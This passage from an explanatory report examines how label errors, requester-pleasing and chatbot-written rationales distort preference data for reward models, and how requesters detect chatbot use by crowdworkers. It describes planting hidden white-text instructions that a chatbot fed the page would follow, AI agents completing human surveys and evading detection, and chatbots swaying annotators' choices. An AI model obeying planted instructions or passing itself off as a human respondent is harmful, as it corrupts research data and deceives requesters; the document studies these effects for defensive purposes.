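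How often people notice a swapped choice also depends on what they are choosing. In *Can chocolate cure blindness?* (Somerville and McGowan, 2016), only 10% to 20% of children failed to notice when researchers swapped their choice of chocolate. Few annotators care as much about which of two chatbot responses wins, so they may miss more swaps.

### Random errors and errors in one direction

Wu also tested how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu took about 160,000 pairs from the Anthropic dataset, reversed the labels on a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them, and trained one model with 86 million parameters and another with 2 billion. Wu left the test labels unchanged, and measured accuracy (how often a model scored the preferred response higher) and margin (how much higher it scored that response on average).

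The smaller model's margin fell by half when about 16% of labels were wrong, and the larger model's when about 33% were. Accuracy hardly changed at first. The smaller model's fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. With half of them reversed, the labels contained no information and accuracy fell to chance. Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The model trained with half the labels reversed did no better than picking at random, although the scores it gave its picks kept rising as it had more responses to choose from.

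The choice formula explains why accuracy is so robust. If a share p of annotators prefer the direct answer and a random share s of all labels is reversed, the share of labels favouring the direct answer becomes

p′ = (1 − s)p + s(1 − p), so p′ − 0.5 = (1 − 2s)(p − 0.5).

Random errors, like carelessness, therefore only shrink majorities unless s exceeds 50%. For close pairs, the difference in scores should halve when s is 25%, which lies between Wu's two results.

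Requester-pleasing moves labels in one direction, and only where the annotator thinks the requester has a preference. The table compares labels of which 20% were reversed at random with labels from annotators who all believe the requester wants hedging (λ = 0.8).

| Pair | Genuine preference | 20% reversed at random | Pleasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct or hedged, most prefer direct | 60% direct | 56% direct | 40% direct |
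| Direct or hedged, most prefer hedged | 40% direct | 44% direct | 23% direct |
| Equally cautious, one clearer | 80% clearer | 68% clearer | 80% clearer |

In the first row, both kinds of error affect about a fifth of the labels, but only requester-pleasing reverses the majority. Requester-pleasing has no effect in the last row, so a developer who checked labels on clarity would find no problem.

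Requester-pleasing may also be harder to detect than random errors in a reward model's test results. Wu could detect random errors by comparing models with others trained on the original labels. But a developer usually tests a reward model on labels from the same annotators who labelled its training data, which contain the same bias. In the first row, a model trained on genuine preferences would favour the direct answer and match 60% of the test labels. A model trained on labels from annotators pleasing the requester would favour the hedged answer and also match 60% of its test labels, and the margin would be the same. To see the difference, the developer needs labels from annotators who believe it wants something else, or who have no reason to act on what they believe it wants.

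The distinction is less sharp after training, because random errors can make a model rely on something irrelevant. Wu found that the smaller model, when trained with half the labels reversed, tended to score longer responses higher (rank correlation 0.39). Wrong labels also do the most damage on close pairs, where requester-pleasing most easily changes the outcome. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest left most of it intact.

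### What a good rationale can show

A fluent, specific rationale is weak evidence of why an annotator gave a label. Some of Wu's participants, with no time to prepare, wrote specific justifications for responses they had just rejected. Someone like Ben has an easier task, because he did choose the hedged answer he has to justify. A developer that cannot find this bias in its test results may therefore not find it in the rationales either.

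A rationale that does not fit the label is more informative than one that does. If an annotator chooses the hedged answer but praises it for clearly stating that the two drugs are safe together, which only the direct answer does, the annotator may have clicked the wrong button, mixed up the responses, or preferred the direct answer all along. The requester can ask which of these happened, preferably without suggesting the answer it hopes to hear.

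## Rationales written by a language model

Wu's participants had to think up their own reasons for responses they had rejected. An annotator using a chatbot can get a fluent, specific reason for either answer within seconds, so the requester may read a rationale that contains none of the annotator's thinking.

### How often workers use a chatbot

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave an early estimate of how often crowd workers use language models, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. The researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words, and trained a classifier on older human summaries and ChatGPT summaries. Depending on the cut-off, it labelled 15 to 21 of the 46 new summaries (33% to 46%) as machine-written. A follow-up on Prolific, *Prevalence and prevention of large language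 model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), put the rate at about a third. Asking workers directly not to use a language model, and showing them the abstract as an image, lowered the rate from 28% to 16%.

Summarising a medical abstract is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot, so other tasks may tempt fewer people to use one. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports that about 9% of 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025 submitted text they had apparently not written themselves, despite measures to deter them. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, a survey about drones that summer, Xu and Malkin (2026) suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk of doing the same. Each group had only about 50 people, so the Prolific figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. Some Mechanical Turk accounts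 may have had no person behind them. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports automated responses from 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk, and from 1% or fewer on every other platform.

The most direct measurement, in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), also gives the lowest rate of AI use. The study matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 submissions and found that ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of them. Although 68% of the workers had used it at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The sample included only weekly ChatGPT users, which probably raises the figure, and left out other chatbots, which lowers it. It also covered studies of every kind, many of which presumably required little writing, so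 the rate for written rationales could be much higher than 1%.

Surveys of workers give lower figures. Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 others, and 11% of those who answered openly said they had ever used AI on a study. A list experiment, which hides individual answers, put the share at 14%. But 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT every week. If those weekly users resembled the 408 workers, at least 43% of the whole sample would have used it on a study. The gap may exist because the 408 had completed more studies. People may also forget asking a chatbot a quick question, or not think of it as help, and hiding individual answers would not correct for that.

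Requesters have noticed the problem but don't agree on what to do about it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text from crowdworkers. Of these, 44 had seen responses they believed a language model had written. Most of the 44 judged by an AI-like style or unusually fast work, and only five used automated detectors. In response, 57% excluded the data, 39% rejected submissions, 39% blocked workers, and 30% took no action against anyone. Speed is a doubtful sign, because the suspected language model users in Xu and Malkin's survey were, if anything, slower, with a median of 10 minutes against 6.

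### Logs of pasting and typing

A web page can record when someone copies, pastes or presses a key. A single paste is weak evidence that a language model wrote the text. In the first study by Veselovsky and colleagues, 41 of the 46 summaries involved pasting, but workers had often pasted phrases from the abstract they were summarizing. Xu and Malkin therefore looked for people who had copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from somewhere else, or who had pasted text for every open question. This rule wrongly flags an annotator who drafts in a word processor, or who writes in Spanish and pastes in a translation.

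It also misses anyone who gives the chatbot a screenshot and retypes its reply. Xu and Malkin doubt that many people would do this, since it saves little time. That is reasonable for long answers, but a 30-word rationale takes about 35 seconds to retype at average typing speed, and someone who struggles with written English might find that worthwhile.

Typing rhythm can sometimes show that a text was retyped rather than composed. People composing a text tend to pause before difficult words and new ideas, while people copying one type more evenly. Condrey (2026), who works for a company in this field, reports in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* that the correlation between the difficulty of the text and the pauses before it is typically 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying. A classifier based on such features would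 rank a genuine text above a copied or faked one in 83% of random pairings, compared with 50% by chance. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) describes studies of exam essays in which similar methods were more than 90% accurate.

All these results come from texts much longer than a rationale. Annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference could write at most 50 words, which leaves few pauses to analyse. Second-language writers may also pause over vocabulary even when copying, so a rationale they retyped could pass as their own.

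Autonomous agents that fill in web pages leave other traces, at least for now. When Xu and Malkin tried three of them on a survey, Perplexity's agent pasted its answers, Anthropic's Claude entered text without triggering the usual keyboard events, which made it detectable, and Google's Gemini refused to do the survey. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) compared seven agents with 56 students and could tell them apart by how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. They warn that later agents may behave more like people. Typing rhythm can also be forged. Condrey notes that an earlier attack succeeded at least 99.8% of the time against systems that identify people by their typing.

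A requester could instead disable pasting. Xu and Malkin tried this on Mechanical Turk, and 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Another 14% sent no keystroke data, perhaps because they had turned off the script that blocked pasting.

### Instructions that only a model would see

Some researchers hide an instruction in the task, for instance in white text on a white background. An annotator who copies the whole page into a chatbot also copies the instruction. If the instruction is to include the word "lighthouse" and a rationale about ibuprofen mentions a lighthouse, a chatbot very likely wrote it. Xu and Malkin report anecdotal successes but did not test the method.

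A hidden instruction fails if the annotator uses a screenshot, copies only the two answers, or notices the odd sentence after pasting it. The chatbot may also ignore the instruction or point it out. The requester can therefore infer very little from a rationale that shows no trace of the instruction. False alarms should be rare, but screen readers can read hidden text aloud, so a blind annotator might follow the instruction in good faith.

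### Classifiers of machine-written text

Classifiers need only the finished text, so a requester can apply them to old datasets. They work best when trained for one task. The classifier that Veselovsky and colleagues trained on summaries was 97% accurate even on abstracts that were not in its training data, whereas a commercial detector recognised only six of ten summaries by ChatGPT.

General detectors can wrongly flag most of what people write in a second language. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) recounts a 2023 test of seven detectors on English exam essays by Chinese students, in which one detector flagged nearly 98% of the essays. More recently, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, using texts from 2018 to 2022 to measure false alarms. The share wrongly flagged still ranged from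 0% to 100%, depending on the detector.

Park and colleagues also tested a professionally edited version of each manuscript. Editing cut one detector's false alarm rate from 17% to 8% and raised another's from 20% to 27%. Legitimate help with grammar could therefore make an annotator's writing either more or less likely to be flagged as machine-written, depending on which detector the requester uses.

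Short texts are even harder to classify. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin reported that its detector treated native and non-native writers differently only in texts under 300 words, and nearly every rationale is shorter than that.

### What a flag is worth

If few annotators outsource their rationales to a language model, even a good detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a detector catches 90% of outsourced rationales and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The table shows the results for 1,000 rationales.

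| Share outsourced | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270 | 35 | 89% |
| 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |

The first row is close to the rate for summaries in 2023, and the last row is close to the overall rate that Sehgal and colleagues measured. The result can be worse for second-language writers. If the detector wrongly flags 30% of their rationales and they outsource 5%, only 14% of the flags are correct.

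A requester can still estimate the overall rate without knowing which flags are right. If π is the share outsourced, then

share flagged = 0.05 + 0.85π.

If the detector flags 9.25% of rationales, the estimated outsourcing rate π is 5%. Veselovsky and colleagues corrected one of their Prolific estimates for detector errors in a similar way. But the error rates have to be measured on writers similar to those who wrote the rationales. If nobody outsources and the detector wrongly flags 20% of the rationales, the formula gives an outsourcing rate of about 18%.

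Combining two methods helps a great deal if their errors are unrelated. If a paste log and a classifier each have the error rates above, 81% of outsourced rationales will get both flags, compared with only 0.25% of the rest. At an outsourcing rate of 5%, about 94% of the rationales with both flags would be outsourced. But the errors may well be related, since someone who polishes every sentence in a grammar checker and pastes it back could trigger both methods.

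Because a few workers do most of the outsourcing, Sehgal and colleagues recommend looking at each worker's record across many tasks. With 20 rationales and a 5% false alarm rate, an honest annotator has only about a 0.3% chance of receiving five or more flags. This calculation also assumes that false alarms occur at random. If a detector mistakes an annotator's style for a model's, it will flag that person repeatedly, and the requester will become more confident in a wrong conclusion.

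### Unusual likeness between annotators

Chatbots tend to give different people similar text. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI answers had an average semantic similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.35 for other answers. The suspected AI answers were also longer and typically covered four themes instead of one. A requester can generate some rationales with popular chatbots and look for annotators whose rationales resemble these or one another's.

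The likeness can have innocent causes, as can overlap between rationales and guidelines. The method also misses annotators who use different chatbots or ask for an informal style.

When there is no text, agreement between labels can help. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, have a language model label the same items as the annotators. They then take only the items to which the model gave the same label, and check whether an annotator agrees with another annotator more often on the same item than on two different items.

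Suppose that, on pairs where the model prefers the hedged answer, two annotators each choose that answer 70% of the time and agree with each other 70% of the time. If we compared their choices on different pairs, they would agree 58% of the time by chance (0.7² + 0.3²), so their score is 70 − 58 = 12 points. An annotator who copies the model always chooses the hedged answer on these pairs, and so agrees with a colleague whenever the colleague chooses it. That happens 70% of the time whether or not the pairs match, so the score is zero.

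The requester's model has to resemble the one the annotator used. Zhang and colleagues found that this condition held well enough to catch people who copy a model's labels or click at random, but not people who see the model's label and then decide whether to follow it. The score also measures only what annotators have in common. Someone with sincere but unusual tastes could score near zero, and annotators who share a belief about what the requester wants could score well.

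### Who chose and who wrote

A label may still record the annotator's own judgement when a chatbot wrote the rationale. For example, an annotator might prefer a hedged answer about ibuprofen, type a few notes in Polish, and ask a chatbot to turn them into good English. The label is as good as it would have been without the chatbot. The rationale may also be accurate, but the chatbot could have added reasons the annotator never had. A requester should keep this label and put less weight on the wording of the rationale.

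If an annotator clicked without reading and then had a chatbot defend the result, the label is close to random, however good the rationale. Xu and Malkin saw signs of this. Only 67% of their suspected AI users correctly answered a multiple-choice question about a paragraph they had just been shown, compared with 91% of the others. The leading chatbots all answered it correctly, so those suspected of using AI may have used a chatbot for the writing and clicked carelessly through the rest.

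Other annotators paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice and reasons. In the data from Sehgal and colleagues, about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, and 55% involved attitudes, preferences or other personal responses. The researchers could not check what people submitted, but many had evidently asked ChatGPT for opinions they were supposed to give themselves.

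A label chosen by a chatbot does not record the annotator's preference, and it can bias the dataset in one direction. Suppose people choose the direct answer 60% of the time and a cautious chatbot chooses it 20% of the time. If the chatbot supplies 9% of the labels, the share for the direct answer falls to 56%. If it supplies 30%, the share falls to 48% and the majority reverses. This looks the same as requester-pleasing, even though nobody has thought about what the requester wants.

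The chatbot's choice may not be stable either. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, asked three models about housing projects, requesting either an answer alone or a reason followed by an answer. The answers differed in 21% to 35% of comparisons, depending on the model, though some of this would have been random variation.

To help identify these labels, the requester could take a pair where one answer contains an absurd error and hide an instruction in the text to prefer that answer. An annotator who reads the pair should reject the flawed answer, so someone who chooses it has probably passed on a chatbot's choice or clicked carelessly. The order of events is a weaker clue. Someone who picks an answer and then leaves the page to get a rationale is more likely to have made the choice alone than someone who copies both answers first.

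### When the argument changes the choice

An annotator may also read a chatbot's argument and be persuaded by it. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested how far such arguments can sway people. The study used 100 everyday questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. Half were about social situations and half about general knowledge. For each question, GPT-4o argued both for and against the plausibility of the official answer and of one wrong answer. People on Prolific gave 3,000 plausibility ratings, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

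| Answer | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, official | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Social, wrong | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| General, official | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| General, wrong | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Arguments against an answer lowered its rating, by more than a point for the official answers. Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers but lowered those of the official ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers may conclude that it is only plausible.

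The ratings without an argument came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of people could explain part of these changes. Comparing the two kinds of argument avoids that problem. Ratings were 0.6 to 1.1 points higher with an argument for the answer than with one against it.

It is less clear that the arguments persuaded people. The researchers had put a single argument on the screen, and participants could have taken it as a hint about which rating the researchers wanted. An annotator who consults a chatbot privately gets no such hint from the requester. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a preregistered experiment from 2025, has the same ambiguity. It showed some of its 410 annotators labels suggested by a language model. These annotators worked no faster but felt more confident, and their labels moved towards the model's. They may have trusted the model, saved themselves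 effort, or assumed that the requester agreed with its suggestions.

If a chatbot persuades an annotator, the label still counts as a genuine preference because it isn't based on the requester's wishes, but it no longer shows what the annotator would have preferred unaided. If hundreds of annotators read arguments from the same chatbot, their labels may agree only because of those arguments.

### Effort and language before pleasing

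People have many reasons to use a language model to write a rationale that are unrelated to the requester's opinions. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) reports that 34% of surveyed Prolific users said they had used a language model to help with open-ended questions. The most common reason, according to *AI in Surveys*, a summary of that study, was that they needed help expressing their thoughts. In the records that Sehgal and colleagues examined, assistance was more common in longer tasks and among heavy ChatGPT users, which suggests that effort and habit play a role.

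Some people who avoided AI told Zhang and colleagues that using it would cheat the research, which is how one would expect Orne's "good subject" to behave. When a requester has asked annotators to write in their own words, using a language model to write the rationale goes against the requester's wishes, so it is, if anything, slight evidence that the annotator is not trying to please.

Annotators who use a chatbot may still be seeking the requester's approval. The instructions in the summary experiments warned workers that the researchers expected high quality and would inspect some of the summaries. An annotator who fears rejection for clumsy English might use a chatbot to make the writing acceptable to the requester, but choose the label freely. To test whether the label is affected too, a requester could randomly allow half of the annotators to use a chatbot for the rationale, and give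 each half a demand treatment. If the stated expectation shifts the labels equally in both halves, permission to use a chatbot has not made annotators more deferential.

Requesters also need to say which kinds of help they allow. In the community survey, 18% of the researchers who gave a view accepted editing or grammar correction, while 12% thought workers should never use a language model. The annotator guidelines for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a preference dataset, covered the use of language models and web search. Without such a rule, honest annotators can disagree about whether a chatbot may correct their spelling. Requesters could also remove one of the main reasons for outsourcing rationales to a language model by letting annotators write in their first language and translating the rationales afterwards.

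Punishing suspected outsourcing could encourage annotators to try to please the requester. If 5% of rationales were outsourced and a requester refused to pay for every rationale flagged by the detector described above, slightly more than half of the rejected rationales would be honest. Annotators who have lost money for writing in their own words have a stronger reason to guess what the requester wants, both in their labels and in their rationales.
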